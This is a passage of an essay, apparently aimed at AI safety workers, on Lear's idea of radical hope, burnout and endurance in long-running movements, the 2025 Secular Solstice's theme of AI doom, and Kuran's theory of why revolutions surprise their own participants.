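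The contrast is instructive but not quite fair to the Sioux. Those at Wounded Knee died because soldiers shot them, not because they were wrong about the buffalo. Sitting Bull had also tried obedience. Sage American History's *Indian Stories* records that in 1883 he told a visiting committee he had done whatever the government wanted. His people depended on it for food and blankets at the time. The Crow also had an option that the Sioux lacked. Army commanders had a reason to want them as allies, because they had been fighting the Sioux since long before the Army arrived.

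Lear says both chiefs deserve respect and declines to judge between them. Taylor thinks the book nonetheless shows that Plenty Coups was more firmly rooted in reality. That seems right about the buffalo, but it doesn't follow that the Sioux would have done well by copying him.

The Ghost Dance illustrates wishful thinking, one of several attitudes that people could confuse with radical hope. Wishful thinkers believe something because they want it, and they usually know exactly what they want. Optimists may have better evidence, but they too need some picture of things turning out well, and Plenty Coups had none that he could describe. Resigned people face the loss and expect nothing good to follow, whereas Plenty Coups faced it and still went to Washington. Havel's hope, the certainty that something makes sense however it turns out, is closest to radical hope, but it requires a person to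 know what makes sense, and Pretty Shield no longer did. Radical hope is for people in her position. It depends more on the future than Havel's hope does, because it would be mistaken if no good life ever became possible.

### Was Plenty Coups right?

Plenty Coups is easy to admire because the Crow are still there. Lear thinks they arguably did better by following Plenty Coups's advice than they would have otherwise. Nader Chokr, in a 2007 review of *Radical Hope*, doubts that events fully vindicated him, and asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow. They kept some of their land, including places that mattered to them, but lost most of it to the government they had helped. Their reservation covered about 8 million acres under an 1868 treaty and covers a little over 2 million today.

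The case for Plenty Coups is stronger if we consider only what he could have known. A small nation with powerful neighbours could not have stopped the settlers, and he could see what had happened to tribes that fought them. But these facts justify his policy more than his hope that the Crow would flourish again in some form nobody could yet describe.

Lear believed he had seen an example of radical hope. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he describes how Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago. She had struggled for a year over how to present it. Seventy Crow people came to Chicago to celebrate, and at a ceremony after their parade, one of the tribe's leaders told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear's point was that Plenty Coups could not have imagined a museum exhibition would count as a coup.

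A sceptic could fairly reply that any welcome event will look like fulfilment if nobody said beforehand what they were hoping for. Radical hope can't fail in the way a forecast can, so success doesn't count for much in its favour either. It helps that a Crow leader, not Lear, made the judgment about Sanders, and that other Crow people were far from sure the hope had come true. When Lear visited their college after the book appeared, tribal elders wanted to know how the Jews had survived, because they did not know whether the Crow would exist in 50 years.

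The theologians Stanley Hauerwas and David Toole, reviewing *Radical Hope* in The Christian Century, call Lear's insights "unwittingly parasitic upon genocide." Lear wrote partly for Americans who felt vulnerable after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their society had destroyed Crow culture. Hauerwas and Toole also reject his preference for Plenty Coups's pragmatism over Sitting Bull's martyrdom. Taylor does not think genocide is the issue. He grants that cooperation might look like collaboration with an oppressor, but calls it wary and vigilant. A conqueror's descendants should indeed be slow to praise the conquered for adapting, and the Crow alliance also harmed other Native nations. None of this makes Plenty Coups's choice wrong, since he didn't create the situation and had to do something about it.

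Lear was also an outsider interpreting a translated remark. He presented the book as an imaginative exercise and repeatedly denied that he was reporting what Plenty Coups really meant. Tucker thinks these disclaimers may leave readers wondering why Lear did not do more to study actual Crow experience. Lear had read widely and visited the reservation, where he made friendships that lasted almost 20 years. When Lear died, a historian who had taught the book wrote to Leiter Reports (2025) that their students had discussed what it would mean to take colonized people's words seriously. Crow writers have given their own accounts of Plenty Coups, among them Phenocia Bauerle and Barney Old Coyote Jr., who introduced the 2002 edition of Linderman's book.

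People with no connection to the Crow have also found the idea useful. *Education and Equality in Australia* (2009), an essay by the Aboriginal leader Noel Pearson, begins with Lear's definition of radical hope. Suzanne Shanahan, who interviewed Lear for Notre Dame, has for years taught Lear's book to students who work with refugees.

Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether people have any reason for such hope. Taylor accepts that they can hope to come through a disaster without knowing what that will involve, but he is less certain that they can sustain the hope without faith in God, history or human resilience. The Crow believed that God protected them, and Plenty Coups trusted his dream. Lear wanted a version of this hope for people without religious belief, and he based it on the claim that the world contains more good than anyone understands. That may be true, but the world presumably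 also contains more evil than anyone understands, so Lear's claim gives people reason to think that an unknown good is possible, but not that it is likely.

The better argument for radical hope is practical. People who despair stop looking for a new way to live, and the Crow could find one only by looking. One of Akash's readers defended stubborn commitment on similar grounds, arguing that it leaves time for something useful to turn up. The argument works only if someone will be around to look and there is something they might find.

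### Losing the idea of merit

AI safety writers seem to have made little use of Lear, but in 2026 the editors of The Point, an American magazine of ideas, applied his book to AI. They worry less about human extinction or unemployment than about the loss of concepts. Their main example is merit, which they compare to counting coups because people use it to decide what deserves honour. When critics of AI complain about cheating, they still assume that a person's own work differs from a machine's. The editors fear that children who grow up with constant offers of help from AI will stop seeing why the difference matters, so that doing the work oneself becomes a hobby, like using a typewriter.

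They extend the worry to authenticity, expertise, deliberation and even romantic love. If a language model trained on a couple's messages can write a perfect love letter, people may find it hard to explain why the lover should write it instead. They think the underlying danger is the attitude that all that matters about a letter or an essay is whether it works.

Chess suggests that merit is more durable than they think. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet people still play, admire the champions and get angry about cheats. But chess has rules that exclude computers, and most jobs do not. An employer who wants a good report has little reason to care who wrote it. Merit may therefore survive in games, schools and other places where people deliberately protect it, while losing its place in the economy.

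Taylor gives another reason to expect a less complete collapse than the Crow suffered. In a modern society, a violinist who can no longer perform may still be a parent, a believer or a campaigner, roles that do not depend on the violin. A Crow warrior had no such alternatives, because even fatherhood meant handing on a warrior's skills. Unlike a slump in classical music, however, AI could damage many of a modern person's roles at once.

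The editors doubt that radical hope suits the worst outcomes. They write that some technology founders look forward to merging people with machines, which would sacrifice the intellect, imagination and practical reason that people need to have any ethical concepts. The Crow lost their concepts but kept the ability to make new ones. The editors would rather preserve the old concepts now, by protecting places where people read, write and argue without AI, than hope that something like them will reappear in the distant future.

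### Three outcomes for humanity

Radical hope applies better to some of the futures an AI safety worker might fear than to others. The worker might fear extinction, a future in which people survive without control over what happens to them, or one in which people are safe but nothing they do is needed.

Radical hope does not apply to extinction. Lear's hope was for a way of life that was "at once Crow and does not yet exist," and only living Crow people could take it up. If everyone dies, no one will be left to find new concepts. A person could still hope that AI systems would have good lives of a kind we cannot now understand, but the consolation would depend on their connection to us, as Scheffler suggested about nonhuman successors. Lear's later book on mourning, *Imagining the End* (2022), suits this case better. He discusses a joke he heard at an academic event on climate change, that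 humanity "will not be missed," and suspects that the people who laughed were avoiding grief.

Survival without control is closer to what happened to the Crow. If AI systems, or the few people who command them, made all the important decisions but left everyone else alive, people could still hope to build a worthwhile life within those limits, and their grandchildren might value things that we would not recognize. But Plenty Coups's strategy might not work for them. He could offer the Army help against the Sioux, send young people to universities and lobby a Congress that sometimes listened. Learning what white people knew protected the Crow because they could learn it just as well. People might have nothing to offer a much more capable AI, and they could not count on catching up by learning from it.

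Adopting the attitude too soon is also dangerous. Plenty Coups accepted the loss of the buffalo because he had no way to stop it. Loss of control over AI has not happened, and many people in the field think it is avoidable. If they began to plan for life under AI as though that loss were certain, they would make it more likely. AI safety workers can prepare for that outcome while still trying to prevent it, as Plenty Coups might have done both if he had thought the herds could still be saved.

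Radical hope fits best where people are safe but their work has become pointless. This could happen even if AI safety succeeds. Researchers who have measured their lives by what they contribute might find that AI systems do the research better, leaving them with no more use for their skills than a retired warrior had for his coup-stick. Unlike the Crow, they would not have been conquered, and they might be rich. But they could still be raising children for a life they did not understand. They could not honestly promise those children that human effort would matter in the old ways. They could teach the children what that effort had meant, as Plenty Coups did for Linderman's readers, and let them decide what counted as an achievement now.

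## How long-running movements kept their members going

Exhaustion can stop people who still have excellent reasons to continue. It stopped Thomas Clarkson, the full-time organizer of the British campaign against the slave trade, in 1794. In seven years he had travelled more than 35,000 miles, often at night, to find witnesses. He had also corresponded with 400 people and written something for the cause almost every year. His memory and hearing were failing, he was so dizzy that he sometimes fell on the stairs, and half an hour of conversation left him soaked in sweat.

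Clarkson blamed the work, which meant hearing about cruelties and travelling hundreds of miles to see witnesses who then turned him down. He was hurt most by what happened to those who agreed to testify. People who profited from the slave trade took revenge on them, and the ruined witnesses came to Clarkson for help. A wealthy sympathizer named Whitbread promised to cover any future losses and kept his promise.

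Clarkson had also spent most of his own money, according to Brycchan Carey, and William Wilberforce had to raise a fund for him. EBSCO's *Thomas Clarkson* gives another reason for his withdrawal. He had openly sympathized with the French Revolution and feared he was doing the cause more harm than good. Both explanations may be true. Clarkson published his own account in 1808, when he had good reason not to dwell on his revolutionary sympathies, but his symptoms sound too specific to be only an excuse.

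Clarkson bought an estate in the Lake District, married, and got to know Wordsworth and Coleridge. Wilberforce kept bringing the slave trade before Parliament until 1799, then paused for four years to give MPs time to think. Clarkson rejoined the committee in 1803 and was soon touring the country for witnesses again. He found the old supporters still loyal, but young people knew little about the subject because the committee had circulated no books for eight or nine years. He worked against slavery for four more decades.

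### Burnout, grief and a reasoned stop

The psychologist Herbert Freudenberger introduced the word "burnout" to psychology in 1974, after watching volunteers at a free clinic in New York wear themselves out. Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire became the standard measure, described it as a combination of exhaustion, cynicism about the work and a feeling of achieving little. Burnout differs from grief, which is a response to loss, and a grieving person may still believe in the work and do it well. It also differs from deciding to stop because one thinks the effort would do more good elsewhere or is doing harm.

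People confuse burnout, grief and a good reason to leave because all three can make someone say there is no point in going on, but they call for different responses. Someone with burnout needs rest and probably different working conditions, while someone in grief needs time and company. Someone with a good reason to leave mainly needs the others to accept the decision. Clarkson may have had both burnout and a good reason to leave.

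Burnout is harder to recognize in people working on apparently hopeless causes. A nurse's feeling that she achieves nothing is a useful warning sign because it is probably mistaken, but the same feeling is a less reliable sign in an AI safety worker, who may be right.

The education scholar Paul Gorski and his colleagues have asked American activists what burned them out. He and Cher Weixia Chen interviewed 22 social justice and human rights activists for a 2015 study, and he, Stacy Lopresti-Goodman and Dallas Rising interviewed 17 animal rights activists for *"Nobody's Paying Me to Cry"*, published in 2019. The activists described feeling heavily responsible for the suffering of other people or animals, but they also blamed their own movements. Colleagues fought each other, and many treated rest as selfish when others were suffering so much. Gorski and Chen call this attitude a culture of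 martyrdom.

These samples are small and cannot show how common burnout is. The researchers also did not compare the activists with colleagues who went through the same quarrels and did not burn out. Exhausted people may remember their colleagues more harshly than is fair. But people in quite different movements made similar complaints, and infighting and guilt about rest are at least things a movement can change, unlike the size of the problem it works on.

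### Living together

*The Persistent Activist* (1997), by the sociologists Downton and Wehr, studied thirty peace activists in Colorado who had kept going after their movement's first burst of enthusiasm. Their *Persistent Pacifism* (1998) lists what sustained these activists. They thought of activism as part of who they were, fitted it into everyday life, felt close to a group and looked for chances to act. They also found ways to handle criticism, family duties and the threat of burnout. Downton and Wehr were particularly struck by how inventively the activists arranged their lives.

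But all thirty had stayed, and activists who quit may have felt just as close to their groups. Some items on the list may also be results of staying, since almost anyone who campaigns for years will come to think of themselves as an activist. Persistent activists also don't necessarily think their cause is hopeless. In 1986, 21 members of Beyond War, an American peace organization, gave interviews about their motives. They had been involved for more than three years on average, and almost all of them were optimistic about achieving peace.

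The Plowshares movement is a harder test of how to keep members going, because its members expect to go to prison. *Two Wars and No Peace in Sight*, in Religion Dispatches, describes how the movement began in 1980, when a few Catholic pacifists broke into an American weapons plant, poured their own blood on documents and hammered on missile parts. Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* opens with three Dominican nuns who entered a nuclear missile site in Colorado in 2002, wearing white protective suits labelled "Citizens Weapons Inspection Team." They later received prison sentences of between 30 and 41 months.

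Between 2000 and 2003, Nepstad observed and interviewed members at Jonah House, a religious community where many Plowshares actions began, and within a wider network of Catholic activists. She then surveyed participants by post. She concluded that the communities strengthened members' commitment by reinforcing their sense that they ought to continue, deepening their attachment to one another, and giving them more to lose by leaving. The communities also offered money, comfort and help with children.

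Nepstad's best evidence comes from comparing countries. American Plowshares groups faced more repression than those in Europe and Australia, yet they established themselves and grew more easily. Times Higher Education's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* reports that she partly credits the American communities, which looked after the families of jailed activists. The German, Dutch and Australian groups acted only occasionally, and the Swedish one broke up over internal tensions. Because the comparison includes groups that failed, it is more convincing than interviews with survivors. Still, it covers only a few countries, and the American movement also had famous leaders, the priests Daniel and Philip Berrigan.

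Even with good support, families carried a heavy burden. Philip Berrigan left the priesthood and founded Jonah House with his wife, Elizabeth McAlister, a former nun. They had three children, and by their own count spent 11 years of their 29-year marriage apart because one or the other was in prison. Other adults in the house could get the children to school, but they couldn't replace a missing parent. This burden probably helps explain why the inspectors of 2002 were three nuns aged between 54 and 67, with no children at home.

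Better studies would also follow people who leave. *Sustained protest activism and protest cycles* (Walgrave, 2006) used the same three kinds of commitment to compare anti-war protesters who had been active for at least a year with newcomers, but it missed everyone who had stopped turning up. In studying Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the volunteers with people whom the organizers had accepted but who never went. Those with close ties to other volunteers were more likely to go. This is fairly strong evidence that friends help people take a frightening first step, but weaker evidence that friends help them stay involved for twenty years.

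### Holding on through the bad years

Some movements go through decades when hardly anyone will join. In a 1989 study of the American women's movement, Verta Taylor called such a period "abeyance", in which a movement cannot advance and a small core keeps its networks and ideas alive. She and the historian Leila Rupp drew on archives and interviews with women active between 1945 and the 1960s.

Taylor's main example is the National Woman's Party. Alice Paul and others had founded it to win women the vote, and after 1920 it campaigned for a constitutional amendment guaranteeing women equal rights. By the 1950s it had only a few hundred active members, many of whom had joined during the suffrage campaign. Some lived together at the party's headquarters, a large house in Washington. Members had close friendships, a strong leader in Paul and one goal that never changed. Each other's company and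 the memory of winning the vote were enough to keep them going without recruits or good news.

When feminism revived in the 1960s, the party could offer it an experienced lobby and a ready-made demand, the Equal Rights Amendment. Party members helped get a ban on sex discrimination in employment into the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress passed the amendment in 1972, but too few states ratified it in time. The qualities that held the party together had also kept it small. Its members were mostly white, well educated and comfortably off, and they made few allies among Black women or trade unionists. Many younger feminists had learned their politics in the civil rights and student movements, and might have managed without the party.

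Taylor's case is good evidence that a small, close group can last through a hostile period. It is weaker evidence of how often such groups last, because those that dissolved in 1952 left historians less to study. Clarkson's committee shows another danger, since it kept its members during its quiet years but stopped circulating books and had to start again with the young.

### Ritual and despair work

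Groups that last usually have rituals. The Plowshares activists prayed together before breaking the law, and the women in Washington marked suffrage anniversaries. Whether rituals help is hard to test, because a group that is already close will enjoy celebrating together.

The anthropologists Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler published a study in 2003 of 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century, including many that collapsed quickly. Religious communes that demanded more of their members, for instance by restricting food or possessions, tended to last longer, but the same was not true of secular communes. The study cannot prove that the demands caused the difference, and communes differ from campaigns. Still, the result gives secular groups a reason to doubt that copying the outward form of religion will bring the same loyalty.

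Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism, designed rituals specifically for people who feared the future. She began running workshops on despair in the late 1970s and set out the method in *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983). Her reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Many people feel pain about threats such as nuclear war.
2. They hide it, because they fear that it will overwhelm them or that others will think them morbid.
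3. Hiding it takes energy and makes them numb, so they avoid the subject and do nothing.
4. If they express it in a group, they learn that others feel the same and that the pain comes from caring about the world.
5. The energy they had spent on hiding it is then available for action.

Participants in Macy's workshops talked about their fears in pairs and groups, often weeping, and later turned to what they could do. Her followers still run the workshops, now mainly about the environment, and participants commonly report feeling less alone and more willing to act. But people who sign up are probably already open to the approach, and these feelings may fade within months. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether participants go on to do more, or keep at it longer, than similar people who don't attend.

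The third and fifth steps are the doubtful ones, since feelings may not work like a store of energy that people can release. The closest trials tested psychological debriefing, in which a counsellor asks people to talk through an accident or attack soon afterwards. A Cochrane review found that a single session did not prevent post-traumatic stress, and one trial suggested that it could make things worse. Frightened campaigners are in a different position from people who have just survived a car crash, but the finding is evidence against assuming that letting feelings out always helps. The fourth step is more plausible because it fits the experience of the AIDS activists of ACT UP, who had no accepted way to admit despair to one another.

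### Breaks, shared roles and small wins

Clarkson's return is the best argument for letting people take long breaks, but it is only one case. Histories of the movement usually leave out campaigners who took a break and never came back. Clarkson also had unusual advantages, including a home, good company and colleagues who kept the committee going. Research on ordinary employees suggests that people feel better on holiday but lose most of the benefit within a few weeks of returning to work. If that holds for campaigners, a fortnight off will do little for someone who goes back to the same quarrels and workload.

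Dividing up the work lets members take breaks. In 1792, when Clarkson was too weak to cover the whole country, his colleague William Dickson took Scotland. After Clarkson collapsed, Wilberforce and the others could go on in Parliament because they had never depended on him for speeches. In 1804 the committee elected new members, including the lawyers James Stephen and Henry Brougham. The evidence that shared roles help comes mostly from histories like this one, but the logic is simple, since nobody can safely rest if the work stops when they do.

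The evidence that small wins keep people going is somewhat better, though it comes from offices. The psychologist Teresa Amabile and her colleagues collected nearly 12,000 diary entries from 238 employees on creative projects, and found that people's best days were most often days when they had made some progress. Good moods may also have helped them make that progress. For campaigners, the more serious problem is choosing wins that advance the cause. In 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade in 1796. Clarkson's committee distrusted the vote, but some supporters were so pleased that they went back to buying sugar.

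A person who collapses stops work, usually without having arranged for anyone to take over. This matters even to an AI safety worker who expects a crisis within five years and may feel unable to take nine years off in the Lake District. The less time there is, the more the work suffers when an experienced colleague is gone for most of it.

### The Solstice of December 2025

On 6 December 2025, nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley theatre for the Bay Area Secular Solstice. Its host, Raymond Arnold, told them, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He meant that AI might wipe out humanity, and he thought this could be the last Solstice.

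Arnold, a web developer who was raised Catholic, invented the Secular Solstice in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. Royster writes in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that it has become the main holiday of the rationalists, a movement for clearer reasoning that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. The 2025 guest list included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIRI.

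A 28-person choir led the evening's singing, and the lights dimmed a little after each sadder piece. Arnold's speech and the song "The Last Lifeboat" came at the darkest point, and the songs became more defiant as the lights came back up. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on the atomic bomb. He hoped that AI, when it came, would find people teaching, singing, playing with their children and calling their elected representatives. Yudkowsky stood up and said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The audience ended by singing about people who leave the earth five thousand years from now.

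Many attendees were grateful. Amanda Luce had worried that the theme would exclude newcomers, but decided afterwards that people who feared AI needed a ritual of their own. In *Little Echo*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agreed with Arnold that the odds were against humanity, but wrote that in the middle of the event he had thought of an old football slogan, "I believe that we will win," though he knew that the team had lost. Anna Tchetchetkine, who helps direct the choir, told Royster that she was less pessimistic than Arnold but found his fear plausible.

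Others were unhappy. One man who had left the 2024 event feeling defiant left this one angry and sad, because the hopeful section seemed weak after what came before. Some people left halfway through, before the parts meant to help them. Arnold had planned a quiet place for people to recover, but the party afterwards was so loud and crowded that some never found it. One person who didn't attend objected that the culture already dwells on pessimism and rewards people for being sad in public.

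Arnold had taken these risks seriously. He had rehearsed three times, inviting people he expected to dislike the theme, and he offered a refund to anyone who left feeling worse. He thought that fewer than a quarter of the audience shared his pessimism, but that many more had grief they had not dealt with. According to Royster, he reported that a small minority had felt "alienated" or "annoyed." He also said it was important to do this once, but he did not think it would be healthy as the annual theme. In Copenhagen that winter, the host left out "The Last Lifeboat" and never blew out the central candle, but *retrospective on copenhagen secular solstice 2025* (2025) announces a darker event for the following year.

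The Solstice has much in common with Macy's workshops, and the evidence for both is weak. People who walked out are probably less likely to fill in a form, and nobody has measured whether those who cried worked better or longer afterward. Arnold's decision not to repeat the theme seems wise. People may need to mourn together once, but a group that gathers every year to hear that it will probably die could make that belief part of its creed.

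### Looking at doom and staying calm

No published survey seems to have measured burnout among AI safety workers, so nobody knows whether they burn out more often than, say, nurses or climate campaigners. The existing writing on the subject consists of advice and personal testimony.

The most detailed advice comes from Ruby, a LessWrong writer and parent who thinks things may have only a 3% or 5% chance of turning out well. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby (2025) compares the situation to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everyone has it. The guide advises people not to comfort themselves with false beliefs or by refusing to think about the danger, but to allow the unpleasant feelings and get on with life. Ruby argues that almost any emotion is bearable and that fighting it makes it worse.

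Ruby draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which teaches people to make room for painful thoughts while acting on what they value. Trials support the therapy for depression and chronic pain, though not this adaptation of it. The rest of the guide gives more ordinary advice, such as to sleep, see friends, have hobbies and enjoy good meals, because these are worth having and because work suffers without them. It also advises people to work hardest when they can see a clear way to help, and to ease off when they cannot. Ruby describes continuing to work as making space for miracles, so that people are ready if some assumption turns out to be wrong.

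One commenter thought the guide sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder, with looking at doom as the compulsion, and recommended spending a few minutes in private imagining that the risk was close to zero. Others doubted that anyone could know enough to be so pessimistic. The first commenter had a point, because Ruby admits to probably looking at doom more than is good for one person, to make up slightly for everyone who ignores it. That may be admirable, but it helps others only if it leads to better decisions. Clarkson spent seven years looking closely at horrors, which helped him find evidence but also contributed to his breakdown.

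Ozy Brennan's article for Asterisk, *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, describes people who expect superintelligent AI soon and remain calm. Brennan quotes Matthew Gray, a board member of the non-profit that runs LessWrong, who has multiple sclerosis. Gray said he was not very worried about the disease getting worse because he was "pretty sure the robots will kill me first." He and others thought AI was a much worse version of a problem everyone already has, that they will die. Brennan objected that losing about 40 years of expected life was still a good reason to be upset.

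Gray's answer deals with one's own death but not with everyone else's. A reader of Brennan's announcement pointed out that leaving work behind is no comfort if AI destroys the work as well. Samuel Scheffler made much the same point with his asteroid example.

A hostile blog post, *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, quotes more of the article, which the blogger finds hard to take seriously. One interviewee said he would prefer to die fighting, by which he meant continuing as operations manager of an AI safety non-profit. Another recommended good whiskey, and a third had become less careful with money. The blogger concludes that these people are pretending to be afraid, because anyone who is truly scared will do uncomfortable things.

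That conclusion does not follow, because terminally ill people often seem calm too, and panicking would not help an operations manager do the job. But the interviews are weak evidence that calm can be learned, because Brennan set out to find calm people. Good salaries and comfortable living conditions also make it easier to stay calm. Most of Gorski's activists had little money, and some already faced hostility.

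### When it becomes hard to leave

Shared houses, songs and close friends would hold a movement together equally well if its cause were mistaken, so its members need to be able to voice doubts and leave.

Nepstad's third kind of commitment, which comes from what members would lose by leaving, is the most worrying. At Jonah House, a member who lost faith in breaking into weapons plants stood to lose a home, most of their friends and help with their children. Many AI safety workers in Berkeley live and spend holidays with colleagues and depend on a few funders. A researcher who decides the risk is small, or a particular project is useless, could lose all of that by saying so.

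Groups also reward members for holding certain opinions. A reader responding to Ozy suspected that many people felt strong social pressure to tell others, and themselves, that superintelligent AI was coming soon. The reader gave no proof, but such pressure would be hard for members to notice, because those who gave in to it would believe what they said. Arnold warned of a related danger, saying that organizers should not use a ritual with a somewhat hypnotic structure to shape what people believe. Some rationalists also treat rejecting religion as an informal condition of belonging, although religious members contribute to LessWrong.

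Near the end of the programme, several people described how they lived with the possibility of doom. Arnold had wanted to include someone who had chosen not to work on AI risk at all, which he considered a legitimate choice, but he never found the right person. This was his greatest regret about the programme.

Some safeguards are simple. Members can keep friends and savings outside the movement, and employers can avoid acting as landlords to their staff. In an earlier article for Asterisk on rationalist groups that had gone badly wrong, Brennan treated isolation from outsiders as a warning sign. A newcomer can also ask what happened to the last few people who left, and whether members still spend time with them. Clarkson's colleagues raised money for him when he stopped campaigning and took him back nine years later. Their help would have been less admirable if it had depended on his promising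 to return.

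## Why participants misjudge their own chances

Members who keep their doubts to themselves also mislead one another, because each hears only what the others are willing to say. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for cases where social pressure leads people to express views in public that they don't hold in private. He used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. If he is right, people working for an apparently hopeless cause may have far more support than they can see.

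The argument has three premises. People who privately agree with a campaigner often hide it, so visible support is a poor guide to actual support. How many people speak up depends on how many others already have, so a small change can set off a large one. Nobody, inside the movement or outside it, can observe how close the silent people are to speaking. A discouraged campaigner who judges the odds by the size of the last demonstration should therefore have little confidence in that estimate. The true odds are not necessarily better, since the silent people may be content or hostile.

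### Ten people and a tipping point

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, assumed that people weigh reputation and integrity when they decide what to say in public. Reputation means the rewards and punishments for taking a side, and integrity matters because people suffer when they profess what they do not believe. They ignore their own tiny effect on the government. Taking the opposition's side becomes more rewarding as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already oppose the government before that person will join.

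Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991). His example is a society of ten people, whose thresholds are percentages:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| After | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

At first only person 1, who is willing to act alone, opposes the government, so opposition stands at 10%. Person 2 stays quiet because he or she will join only once it reaches 20%, and everyone else stays quiet too. The government appears to have the loyalty of nine people in ten, and that would not change without some outside event.

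Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter with an official, and his threshold falls from 20 to 10. He joins person 1, which raises opposition to 20%. That is enough for person 3 to join, and the resulting 30% is enough for person 4. Persons 5 to 9 then join one by one, at 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Only person 10 holds out. Opposition has grown from 10% to 90%, although just one person's threshold changed.

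If person 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, person 2 would still have joined, but the revolt would have stopped at 20%. Before the encounter with the official, both societies had one dissenter and nine apparent loyalists, so even the dissenter could not have told which one she lived in.

Expectations can make the odds unclear even if people don't hide what they think of the government. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, also imagined ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to bring the government down. Each person's cost of taking part is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of winning, and only that person knows it. A person gains by joining if the cost, as a share of that value, is lower than the chance of being the decisive third rebel. If each person joins with probability *c*, the chance that exactly two of the other nine join is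 36*c*²(1 − *c*)⁷. In equilibrium this chance must equal *c*, because *c* is also the highest cost anyone will accept.

The equation has three solutions: 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. In the first, everyone expects the others to stay at home, so nobody joins. In the second, the revolt succeeds less than 0.5% of the time, and in the third, it succeeds about 57% of the time. The government and the distribution of costs are the same in all three, so working out the odds also requires knowing what the ten people expected of one another.

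### Who foresaw 1989

In June 1953, half a million East Germans took part in a revolt, which the authorities crushed. There were no more mass demonstrations for 36 years. Most East Germans went into 1989 without hope, according to *Das letzte Jahr der DDR* (Kowalczuk, Segert and colleagues, 2019). On 25 September people in Leipzig began to demonstrate every Monday, and on 6 November more than 300,000 turned out. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and within a year East Germany no longer existed.

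In early 1990, at Kuran's request, a polling institute asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Only 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. The true share who foresaw it was probably even lower, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. West Germans were hardly better at predicting what would happen. In a 1989 survey reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*, 6% "absolutely" expected the two countries to unite in the foreseeable future and 17% thought they probably would.

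The experts did no better than the participants. Berfrois' *The Greatest of Surprises* reports that virtually no Western scholar or official saw the Soviet collapse coming, and that only one Soviet dissident did. That was presumably Andrei Amalrik, who asked in a 1969 essay whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He correctly expected it to break up, but wrongly thought a war with China would be the cause.

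Earlier revolutions had surprised even people who had strong reasons to watch for them. Kuran recounts that Lenin, speaking in Switzerland at the start of 1917, did not expect his own generation to live to see a revolution in Russia, but the tsar fell within weeks. In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran to be an island of stability. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini was telling the public that the Iranian monarchy was about to collapse, but he told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. In December 1978, the month before the Shah left Iran, Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out in April.

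These stories are strong evidence that participants can be far too pessimistic, but we can't learn much from them about how often this happens, because Kuran chose revolutions that happened. Other exiles doubted, as Lenin did, that they would live to see their revolution, and they were right.

The theory is also hard to test. Whether or not a revolt happens, anyone can say afterward that the thresholds must have been ordered to produce that outcome. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014) adds that such models rest on people's preferences and identities, which are difficult to measure. Kuran predicts that revolutions will keep surprising people, and he does not claim to be able to forecast them.

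Crossing a threshold doesn't always produce a sudden change, either. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), a mathematical study of Tunisia's uprising, finds that one person's rebellion can tip a society into revolt, but that the number of rebels rises gradually if people keep to the same contacts. In Tunisia, trade unions and political parties created new connections, which helped the revolt spread. A movement whose members talk mainly to each other may have less reason to expect a sudden breakthrough.

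### When insiders hope for too much

Preference falsification can also make a cause look stronger than it is. In Kuran's example, some of the nine people who end up in opposition may still prefer the old government and have joined only because it has become risky not to. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters switched to Khomeini's side. A leader looking at a large crowd cannot easily tell who believes in the cause and who joined out of caution. Kuran thinks this is one reason revolutionary governments turn so quickly to repression, since their leaders remember how fast their predecessors' support disappeared.

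A cause can also fail when nearly everyone would benefit from its success. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that small random differences in a group's membership and thresholds can stop collective action even when the members have a strong interest in the outcome. In the ten-person society, for example, a campaigner who correctly believed that nine people wanted change would still have been wrong to expect a revolt if Person 3's threshold was 30.

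The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues questioned 1,300 residents of Leipzig at the end of 1990. A large share said they had believed that their own actions could make a political difference. Opp concludes that the protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. His finding and Kuran's could both be right, though they seem opposed, because a person could have expected nothing in early 1989 and a great deal by October, with 100,000 others in the street. Lohmann objected to Opp's conclusion that the answers fit accurate beliefs just as well, and that people would have answered differently if the revolution had failed. Her second objection applies to anyone who asks about expectations after the event, including Kuran.

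In 1946 some atomic scientists thought international control of the bomb was within reach, but neither superpower would accept the other's terms. Campaigners usually know their own supporters much better than the people whose agreement they need. That can make them too hopeful as easily as too gloomy.

### Hidden support for restricting AI

For AI, the argument must be split in two, because success depends partly on what people will support and partly on whether anyone can make very capable AI systems safe.

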